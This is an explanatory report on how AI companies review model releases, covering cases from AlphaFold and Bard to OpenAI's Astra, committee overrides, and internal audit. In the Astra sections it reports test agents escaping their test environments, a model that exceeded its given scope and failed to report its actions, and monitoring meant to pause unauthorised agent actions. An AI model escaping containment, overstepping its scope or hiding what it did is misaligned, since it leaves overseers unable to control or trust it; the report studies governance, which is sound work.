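DeepMind began reviewing AlphaFold around 2020, when it realised that the system might solve the problem of predicting a protein's shape. DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the possible consequences, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, according to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues.

DeepMind concluded from the discussions that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to harm people with proteins, because an attacker would still face many practical obstacles. Many of the experts also argued that free and widespread access would do the most good. DeepMind released the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public database that had grown to more than 200 million predicted structures by September 2022.

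The consultation also changed the product. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the outside experts convinced it to keep them and to show clearly how reliable each part of a prediction was. Biologists could then decide when to trust a prediction and when to use another method. The experts also urged DeepMind to help neglected fields directly, and it formed partnerships with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which was working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

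DeepMind's Operating Principles at the time included commitments to social benefit, scientific excellence and sharing knowledge responsibly, alongside four excluded areas much like Google's. None of the exclusions applied. DeepMind seems to have decided the question of open access on grounds of social benefit, and its commitment to scientific excellence best explains why it kept the uncertain predictions. The case is more informative about the value of outside experts than about the committee, because the Institutional Review Committee endorsed the release plan but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues credit the experts with the main change.

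They also reported in 2022 that they knew of no misuse. This only weakly supports the decision, since the release was recent and anyone using AlphaFold to make a weapon would have tried to hide it.

*Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, reports that DeepMind put AlphaFold 3 through its Ethics and Safety Assessment in 2024, with help from outside experts. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback. By then, DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development, from virologists to national security specialists.

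DeepMind assessed the risk mainly by comparing AlphaFold 3 with resources that were already available. AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins interact with DNA and other molecules, but it cannot design new ones. Anyone could already look up the structures of many viruses in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, or use other prediction tools. DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially raise the risk beyond what those resources already allowed.

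This closely matches one of the factors in Google's 2018 principles, whether a technology is unique or generally available. The factor is reasonable because withholding a tool prevents little harm if people can easily get another that works as well. But if every developer compares its new model with the best ones already available, each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. OpenAI avoids some of this problem in its second tier for weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. After enough years, though, a fixed baseline like this will make a model look dangerous for abilities that anyone can download.

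Griffin and colleagues also spend several pages on benefits, which they think other work on AI and biosecurity has neglected. For example, researchers in Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria protein that is a promising target for a vaccine. This is a good use of Google's instruction to count the harm of not launching, because it relies on work scientists had already done with an earlier version of AlphaFold. However, DeepMind published the document to accompany a launch, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, helped write it.

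DeepMind offered most of AlphaFold 3's abilities through a free website at launch. It also tried out limited screening of users' requests there, mainly to learn how to screen more powerful models later. A company can usefully test a safeguard on a model that does not need it yet if it expects to need the safeguard in two years.

### Imagen, Parti and LaMDA

Google was most explicit about its principles in the review of the Wikipedia dataset on gender. It linked accountability to the reviewers' request for a data card, and scientific excellence to the researchers' decision to publish the dataset. In its other published cases, readers must infer more of the connection between decisions and principles.

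Google's reviewers worried that Imagen and Parti might produce deepfakes, violent or pornographic pictures of people, and harmful stereotypes. Google at first blocked all pictures of people, then allowed people without photorealistic faces. This decision best fits the principle that AI should be "built and tested for safety," because Google relaxed the strict rule only after a test.

Google said its classifier, the software that detected photorealistic faces, worked well in this narrow test, but it did not report an error rate. Blocking such faces reduced the risk that someone would pass off a generated picture as a photograph of a real person but, as Google acknowledged, did nothing about stereotypes.

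Google kept its image generator Imagen from the public partly because of the stereotypes in its pictures. The system relied on text encoders, which turn written requests into a form the image model can use, and Google had trained these on largely unfiltered material from the web. In small internal assessments, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to show professions in line with Western gender stereotypes. It also encoded social and cultural biases in pictures of events and objects. Human judges liked its pictures much better without people in them. The principle against unfair bias clearly influenced the decision, as did the principle on scientific excellence to a lesser extent.

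The two decisions differed partly because researchers could measure one problem better than the other. Whether a face is photorealistic is roughly a yes-or-no question, and a classifier for this already existed. Google noted that researchers had done much less work on measuring social bias in image generators. Without an accepted measure, the team could not estimate the likelihood of harm or show that a safeguard had reduced it.

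Google's staff complained about the block on images of people because competitors' tools had no such rule, and a committee will often hear this complaint. The lack of a rule elsewhere is relevant to the harm of not launching, since people can use those other tools, but it does not make the company's own product any safer. Google responded sensibly by looking for a safer way to allow some images of people instead of simply copying its competitors.

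Google reviewed LaMDA, a conversational model, eleven times. It describes three concerns about the model: fairness, factual accuracy, and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. Researchers tested the quality and safety of LaMDA's answers and whether facts supported them. Google also let outsiders try the model through AI Test Kitchen, a website for experimental applications.

The concern about bias comes straight from Google's 2018 principles, and the principles on safety and scientific excellence cover much of the rest. It is hard to say which of these principles changed anything. LaMDA's eleven reviews could mean that the reviewers kept finding problems, or that each new use of the model needed its own approval, as a careful process would require. A committee that wants to learn from the case would need to know what the team changed after each review.

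### Copilot Health

Microsoft's Copilot Health is the most recent of these cases. It is a part of the Copilot chatbot where people can ask about their health and add medical records or data from wearable devices. Because health information is sensitive, the product went through a Sensitive Uses review before a limited launch in May 2026.

Microsoft describes two main risks. Copilot might base an answer on a poor source, such as a stranger's blog, or it might answer without knowing enough about the person. In Microsoft's example, someone asks about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. A reply about muscle strain might be good advice for most people, but a long flight raises the possibility of a blood clot.

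The team matched a safeguard to each risk. It addressed poor sources by using a published framework from the National Academy of Medicine to favour credible ones, and by adding Harvard Health information cards for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It addressed missing information by designing Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated the product for safety and clarity. Clinical and safety experts also helped to design large automated tests.

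Of Microsoft's six AI principles, reliability and safety clearly mattered most. The team also considered inclusiveness, consulting Microsoft's disability and accessibility specialists early on.

The published account does not report how often Copilot Health gave a dangerous answer before or after the team added the safeguards, so outsiders cannot estimate the remaining risk. Even a low rate could matter, because people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. If one system answered them all and gave a dangerous answer to one in a million, it would give about 50 dangerous answers a day.

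Microsoft first opened Copilot Health only to selected American users aged 18 or over, the same population that had taken part in its research before the release. In Google's formula, this kept the frequency low while the team learned more about the likelihood. Holding the product back would also have carried risk, because many people would have kept putting their health questions to Bing and the ordinary Copilot, which lacked some of its safeguards.

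## Conditions, refusals and overrides

Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected American adults first, so its review ended somewhere between full approval and refusal, as did most of the reviews that companies have described. A committee can give four possible answers, and each requires different follow-up work.

| Outcome | What the team may do | What the committee should write down |
|---|---|---|
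| Approval | Launch the version it described | The version, users and uses that the approval covers |
| Approval with conditions | Launch after meeting some conditions, and meet the rest by a set date | An owner, a deadline, the evidence required and what would reopen the case |
| Rework | Come back with a changed project | Which changes would be enough |
| Refusal | Stop | The reasons, and whether they rule out one use or the whole technique |

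### Making a condition stick

Conditional approval is easy to give because it leaves everyone fairly happy. The product then launches, and the engineers who promised a safeguard move on to other work.

The committee approved the hospital software from the previous section because nurses would recheck every patient it ranked low. "Nurses will recheck" is a poor condition, since nurses could recheck everyone and still miss the urgent cases. Without any safeguard, the software would cause the loss of 100 years of healthy life a year, and the committee's two-to-one rule allows at most 30. The nurses must therefore catch at least 70% of its dangerous mistakes, which the company can test.

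Each condition should have one named owner with the power to get it met. If a condition depends on a hospital's nursing shifts, for example, the software's developers cannot arrange them, so the best owner may be the manager of the hospital contract, who can withhold the software. The approval should also lapse if the deadline passes without evidence that the condition has been met. Otherwise the committee has to argue for stopping a product that is already making money.

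For evidence, the company could add made-up patient records to the nurses' queue and count how many they catch. A test with 50 records would be too small. To be reasonably sure that the true catch rate was above 70%, the committee would have to require 41 catches, and nurses with a true rate of 80% would fail that test more than half the time. With 200 records, the pass mark would be 152, and the same nurses would pass about 93% of the time.

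The committee should reopen the case if the developers change the model, another hospital wants to use it, or the hospital cuts the time nurses have for rechecking. It should also reopen the case if a patient is badly harmed, even if the last test went well.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it has to reach. One suggested measure is how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. OpenAI also promises to reassess the safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and a significant change in how it offers a model can require new reports. The chief executive or a designee is responsible for providing the staff and money. But the framework sets no deadlines for safeguards that need more work, and an approval does not lapse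 if nobody does that work.

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's release of Astra is an unusually well-documented approval with conditions. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI found that the model might be at the Critical threshold. The next day, it announced the finding and a pause on some internal work, having told Axios first, according to the site's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

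*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin also notes that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

Only some of the pauses that summer were a response to what Astra itself could do. OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

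By then OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra. In a laboratory test, OpenAI's experts let the model attack a widely used browser, supervising it only for safety and giving it no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside laboratory, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI still put Astra in the Critical category.

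OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The company says it delayed parts of the release but does not give the original date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

The most important condition was the limit on who could use Astra's full cyber abilities. After the first testers, OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The restriction's effectiveness depends on how well OpenAI vets the people it lets in.

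Another condition was automatic monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions, which can pause a customer's task if the model seems to be acting without authority. OpenAI does not use this monitoring on one developer interface, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another, OpenAI monitors some requests but cannot pause them automatically.

OpenAI published much more evidence about these safeguards than companies usually do, but it was less careful about the order of events. On 1 September it announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it added a warning to its alignment results that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

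The case should also have stayed open after launch. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An always-on agent gives a model more chances to do something unauthorised than a chat session does, so reviewers should reassess an approved model when it is used in this kind of new product.

### What the Safety Advisory Group recommended

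The public record does not show what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advised about Astra. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not mention the group. In the system card, OpenAI says that an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's "recommendation" and leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient".

This sentence confirms that the SAG made a recommendation before the launch. It suggests that the group favoured release and leadership agreed, but it would also be true if the SAG had asked for another month of tests and the chief executive had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI could clarify which happened in one more sentence, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

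### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed later that day that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the clearest public example of a leading developer refusing to launch a nearly finished model on safety grounds.

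Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the scope it had been given and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because a user cannot correct an agent that oversteps and then hides it. They also mattered more in this model than in a simple chatbot, because people expected its main improvement to be in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

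Neither fault is the kind of dangerous capability that OpenAI's thresholds measure, but the SAG could still have objected to both under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can argue that a powerful model is safe by showing that it consistently follows instructions or that it has very little tendency to deceive. GPT-6.1's results would have weakened both arguments.

But it is unclear whether the SAG considered the model. The group may have recommended against release, GPT-6.1 may have failed an earlier alignment test that it had to pass to go further, or leadership may have decided without waiting for a recommendation. The difference matters to anyone copying OpenAI's arrangements, because the advisory group worked in the first case but wasn't needed in the other two.

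The refusal probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have a few months earlier, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and customers already had a new flagship model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The same executives could have decided the other way, and outsiders might never have seen the test results.

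There is no public sign that reviewers and management disagreed in either Astra case. Three older cases provide more evidence about such disagreement, though much of it comes from journalists and former employees.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without advance approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies' agreement required that approval.

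Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw said Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also said the safety board had not reviewed the tests in advance but had approved them later. OpenAI told the Times in general terms that it was proud of its safety record.

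OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and asked about it. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for only one.

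This was a bypass rather than an override, because there was no recommendation to override. Giving the joint safety board a stronger veto would not have helped, because on paper it already had to approve the test. A technical barrier might have worked better, such as requiring Microsoft's engineers to get a code from the board before they could connect an unreleased model to a public product.

If Microsoft's first denial was an honest mistake, then its spokesman could not easily find out which model the public had been using 18 months earlier. A register of approvals, with the model version and date, would have settled the question in minutes.

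### Google's chatbot

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The reviewers worked for Jen Gennai, who ran the team that applied Google's AI principles. According to the newspaper's sources, Gennai removed the recommendation not to launch from their risk assessment and played down the risks.

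Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added further risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. In a statement to Bloomberg, which published its own investigation the same month, she said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They decided on a limited experimental launch with more guardrails and disclaimers.

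Both sides therefore agree that the head of the review team edited the assessment and that more senior people made the decision. They disagree about whether the edits weakened the assessment. Google could resolve this by publishing both versions, but has not.

Gennai's remark about experiments may matter more than the edits. If reviewers can advise against an ordinary product but not an experiment, a product team has a reason to call its product an experiment. Bard was open to the public in two countries, and its answers could mislead users whether or not Google called it an experiment.

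Google's leaders had a reasonable argument for launching. Similar chatbots were already available, a limited release would show how people used this one, and users could check for some of the mistakes themselves. The leaders could have made this argument and still left the reviewers' objection in the file. If the Times's sources are right, they may not have known they were rejecting a recommendation.

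### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington about the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from internet text. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

In October, a reviewer approved the paper in Google's internal research review. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and what exactly they had said, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. In early December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

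Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied for the company in an email to staff, which he later made public. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also wrote that it had gone to the conference before the full review was finished, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule. Pichai later apologised that Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but he did not concede that the decision about the paper was wrong.

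In this case, the reviewers initially approved the paper and managers overruled them. Dean's scientific objections may have been sound, but missing references are normally a reason to ask for revisions, and an author can add two paragraphs on energy efficiency in an afternoon. Google instead asked for a withdrawal and did not disclose to the authors who had raised the objections. A university ethics board could not have refused a project that way.

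The case illustrates that a more powerful review committee does not always make a company safer, because the company can also use the committee's power of refusal to block research that embarrasses it. Reuters reported later that December that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked for a more positive tone in at least one of them.

### The cases compared

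| Case | What the company confirmed | What others reported | Still unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 2026 | A pause on some internal work, then release with conditions after a SAG recommendation | Repeated escapes by test agents in the weeks before | What the SAG recommended |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No release, after worse results than its predecessor on two tests | The plan for an October launch | Who decided, and whether the SAG reviewed it |
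| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Small tests without prior review by the joint safety board, after a denial | OpenAI's directors heard of it from an employee | Why nobody asked for approval first |
| Bard, 2023 | Gennai edited the assessment; senior leaders approved a limited launch | She removed a recommendation not to launch | Whether her edits weakened the assessment |
| Gebru's paper, 2020 | Managers decided that an approved paper was not good enough to publish | Gebru had to ask who objected and why | Whether she resigned, and whether Google applied its usual rules |

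### Advice or veto

Most of the groups in this report advise an executive, who makes the decision. The best reason for this is accountability. If a launch goes badly, the board can dismiss the chief executive who approved it, and regulators and courts know whose decision to examine. If a committee of nine people had a veto, they would share the blame for any launch they failed to stop, which would give the chief executive an excuse.

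Advisers may also be more candid when their advice is not binding. A reviewer with a 30% suspicion that something is wrong can say so in an advisory meeting. If the same remark would cancel a product that 200 people have worked on for a year, the reviewer may keep quiet until the suspicion reaches 80%. And management would take much more care to appoint agreeable people to a committee that could block its plans.

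The need for speed justifies letting an executive stop work without the committee, but not launch without it, because launches are rarely so urgent. OpenAI took only one night to go from its conclusion about Astra to a public announcement and a pause, and no company should have to convene a committee before it stops something dangerous. However, OpenAI's rule that leadership can act without the SAG covers both stopping and launching. To keep advisers from delaying a launch indefinitely by not reaching a view, a company can give them ten working days and then let the decision go ahead with their doubts on file.

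The person who decides whether to launch a product usually gains from launching it. Executives often own shares, have promised products to investors, and are watching their competitors. The senior leaders who approved Bard's release included people from the product and business sides of Google, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. They may have weighed the risks honestly, but their stake in the launch would have made it hard for them to notice bias in their own judgment.

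The argument about candour can also be used against purely advisory review. Reviewers will probably write fewer objections if they see management ignore them or find that someone has edited them. After a few years, the committee may appear to agree with management about everything.

A made-up example shows what an override is worth. Suppose a committee objects to 20 launches over a few years. It is right about 12, which would do serious harm, and wrong about the other eight. If the committee has a veto, the company avoids all 12 harmful launches but loses eight good products. Now suppose management can override the committee and does so eight times.

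| How management chooses its eight overrides | Harmful launches that go ahead | Good products saved |
|---|---|---|
| It knows something the committee does not | 2 | 6 |
| It ignores the risks and picks the most profitable | About 5 | About 3 |

The power to override is useful only if management is better than the committee at spotting false alarms. The board can check this if someone keeps a list of overrides. If management overrode eight objections without regard to risk, the chance that two or fewer of those overrides turned out to be harmful would be less than 2%. The directors could therefore learn a good deal from even a short list, as long as the harm shows up within a few years and somebody looks for it.

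This kind of learning does not work for catastrophes, because even one is too many and a company cannot tell from a clean record whether it had good judgement or luck. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for the few decisions that a company cannot undo, such as letting anyone download a model that might help make a biological weapon. Advice and a good record of overrides are probably enough for the hospital software, because the company can withdraw a bad version within a day.

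### Between advice and veto

A company can keep the decision with an executive and still make the committee harder to ignore. The easiest way is to require anyone who overrides the committee to sign a written reason, which is kept with the committee's original recommendation. Even a short reason, such as "We launched because rival products carry the same risk and we can withdraw ours in an hour", is enough for a director to dispute and to check later.

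OpenAI promises to document the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to record why leadership rejected a recommendation. The record could therefore contain a careful objection from the SAG without leadership's response to it.

A stronger measure is to notify the board before a launch, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy. A company that finds this too burdensome could notify the board only of overrides. In the example above, the directors would have received just eight notices in several years. The notice has to arrive early enough for them to act. If it arrives the evening before a launch, when the company has already briefed journalists, it mostly makes the directors share the blame for the decision.

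In a stronger version, the chief executive could approve anything the review committee supports, but only the board's safety committee could approve something the review committee opposes. One person would still be accountable for nearly all launches, but management would not decide the cases where its conflict of interest matters most. The main drawback is delay, because directors have other jobs and would need independent technical help to judge a dispute about test results.

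For its most dangerous models, a developer could go further and adopt the American university rule, under which officials may overrule an ethics board's approvals but not its refusals. To guard against the misuse seen in the Gebru case, the developer would need to require managers who block a paper to give the authors their reasons and a chance to answer.

Outside assessors who can talk to staff are more likely to hear about objections that never reached the official file. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes.

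All of these designs give management a new reason to settle disagreements before the committee makes a formal recommendation. An executive who doesn't want to write to the board can ask the committee's chair to change a "no" to a "yes, with conditions", and then there is no override to report. If the Times's sources are right, the Bard assessment changed at this stage. The review committee should therefore send its recommendation directly to the board's safety committee at the same time as to management, and keep the earlier drafts.

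## Independence, staffing and whether review changes projects

Directors can learn from a list of overrides how often management went against the committee, but not whether its reviews improved any project. AI developers have published very little about that. The best evidence comes from Stanford University, where Bernstein and colleagues ran the Ethics and Society Review and then asked researchers what it had changed.

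### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers applying for grants from Stanford's AI institute had to write a short statement about the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. Early on, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers also required them to say how they would change the design to deal with each risk.

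The funder first selected proposals on scientific merit. At least two professors then read each one, one from a related field and one from a different field, and rated their concern from one to five. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel sent back 16 of the 41 proposals, including all six large grants, and eventually supported every one.

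In one large project, a team was building AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to limit its design to classrooms with a teacher present and to test the tutors with diverse groups. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, that team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, but it accepted no limit on what it would build.

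Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The later journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although more than a third of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required.

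The interview results were less favorable. Of 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were large. One engineer's team was considering making privacy the main subject of its research on buildings. Six researchers said it was too early to tell, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have helped if the team had not already collected its data.

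Self-reports like these are good evidence that researchers saw the review as more than paperwork, but weak evidence that it prevented harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers would have done without the review, and some had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Respondents may also have wanted more funding from the same institute. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects whose researchers did not answer, the share of projects influenced would fall from 58% to below 40%.

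On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel raised risks that the researchers had left out of their statements. This is better evidence that the panel was useful because it does not depend on anyone's memory or gratitude, though a project can still leave a risk unsolved after the panel raises it.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. In one, chemists were developing software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. The examples in the statement form made them realize that someone could use the software to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the team consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI does not give a newer figure for how many projects changed their design.

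A company could, at little cost, better measure whether review changes projects. It could save each project plan as submitted to the committee, compare it with what launches, and ask someone outside both the project team and the committee which differences came from the review. It could also randomly assign some low-risk projects to full review and, a year later, compare complaints about them with complaints about the rest.

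### What ethics staff in companies report

The Stanford panel had influence because researchers could not get their funding without it. Few reviewers inside companies have been able to withhold anything that gave them similar influence.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff's colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and cared mainly about the launch date. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for a team that got in the way of a launch.

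Many teams came for advice only after they had trained a model, when the ethics staff could do little except delay it. Staff also struggled to show results in companies that judged people by revenue or user numbers. One intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and the intern never saw anyone manage this. The team had three different bosses during the three-month internship because of reorganisations.

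Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director elsewhere said there had been no need to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

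Without authority, the staff relied on persuasion. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This works as long as the safer product is also the better one. Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) and found the same tactic, along with appeals to future regulation. They argue that this approach leaves companies with a narrow ethics that does little to address harms that are legal and don't make the product worse.

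People who objected more openly felt they were risking their careers. A man who had started the AI ethics work at one company left because he expected to become its whistleblower and, he said, "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees from marginalised groups often felt this risk more strongly, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

A small minority worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, which sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the arrangement, which is modest support for formal review, but there were only a handful of them.

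Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who took part may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been unable to talk. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of how reviewers lose influence than of how often it happens. Most interviewees also had less formal power than a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can at least require a written answer to its questions.

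### Who appoints, pays and informs the reviewers

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the main choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, whether it sits inside or outside the company, who its members are, how it makes decisions and what resources it gets. The paper describes options without recommending one design for every company. This seems right, since a firm that sells hospital software needs different experts from one that trains frontier models.

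The reporting line probably matters most. If the head of review works for the head of product, the same person sets the launch date and the reviewer's bonus. Having the reviewer report to the chief executive instead helps less when the chief executive is the launch's biggest supporter. Under the Basel Committee's principles for banks, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. An AI developer could partly address the problem by giving its head of review the same protection and regular private meetings with directors.

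Review also requires enough staff. If each of Microsoft's 450 or so Sensitive Uses cases a year took one specialist a week, the company would need about ten full-time reviewers. A committee of busy executives meeting every two weeks could not do this work and would have to rely on what the project teams told them.

A review team's budget for frontier models has to include computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Superalignment did research rather than launch reviews, but a review team that has to ask for each test run would have the same problem. A fixed allocation that product teams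 cannot use would be safer.

Short terms that management can renew, like those of the SAG's members, discourage dissent because a member who opposes a launch could be replaced before the next one. Three-year terms, with removal only by the board, would make objecting less risky. Longer terms also make it more likely that members' expertise becomes outdated, since someone appointed for knowledge of chatbots may know little about agents two years later, but the company can bring in temporary specialists to fill such gaps.

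Reviewers should be able to use the unreleased model, read the raw test results and talk to the people who ran the tests. Developers who help write their own assessment, as they do at Google DeepMind, may leave out a worrying result because they think it is a fluke. A reviewer who sees only the assessment would have no reason to ask about that result.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Even a well-paid, well-informed committee can do its work badly. Somebody has to check the checkers, and many banks and insurers organise this through the "three lines" model. Schuett applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, first released in 2022. For the hospital software that ranks patients, it might look like this:

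| Line | Who | What they do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: builders | Developers and the product manager | Find and reduce risks while they build the software | Head of product |
| Second: risk staff | The review committee and its analysts | Require nurses to catch at least 70% of dangerous mistakes, and check the evidence | An executive outside the product division |
| Third: internal audit | Auditors who had no part in the project or its review | Check that the test of the nurses took place, and that the committee reopened the case when the hospital cut their time | The board of directors |

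Schuett argues that the model can expose risks that nobody is responsible for managing. The developers may assume that the committee is monitoring how the hospital uses the software, while the committee assumes that the developers are. The model also gives directors a source of information independent of management.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first released in 2023, Schuett describes the third line as an internal audit team that continuously assesses how well the company manages risk. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It can also take reports from whistleblowers. It might check whether teams met the conditions of 20 approvals from the past year, but unlike the review committee, it does not need to decide whether a particular model is safe.

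Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, costs money and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find faults, and that there is little direct evidence it would reduce risks from AI. The nearest evidence is Matthew Ege's 2015 finding that ordinary companies with better internal audit were less likely to have misconduct by management. That is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both good auditors and honest managers.

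The most serious objection also comes from banking. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It said that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the revenue. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made similar criticisms in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, and added that risk staff often lacked the necessary skills.

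All of this could easily happen at an AI developer. If senior leaders on DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also run projects under review, the people assessing risk include people building the projects. Finding reviewers with the right skills may be harder than in banking, because the people who best understand a new model's abilities are usually the ones who trained it. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that staff completed every form without noticing that the test was too easy.

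Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. The survey was not limited to internal auditors, but the remedy is the same for them. The board should see a list of overdue recommendations with a manager's name beside each.

This governance model has influenced practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who provide assurance. Microsoft says independent internal audit covers its Frontier Governance Framework, but neither example shows how good the auditing is.

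### Google moves its responsibility team

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal revealed that Google planned to move its 90-person responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal's report described an internal email and message-board discussions.

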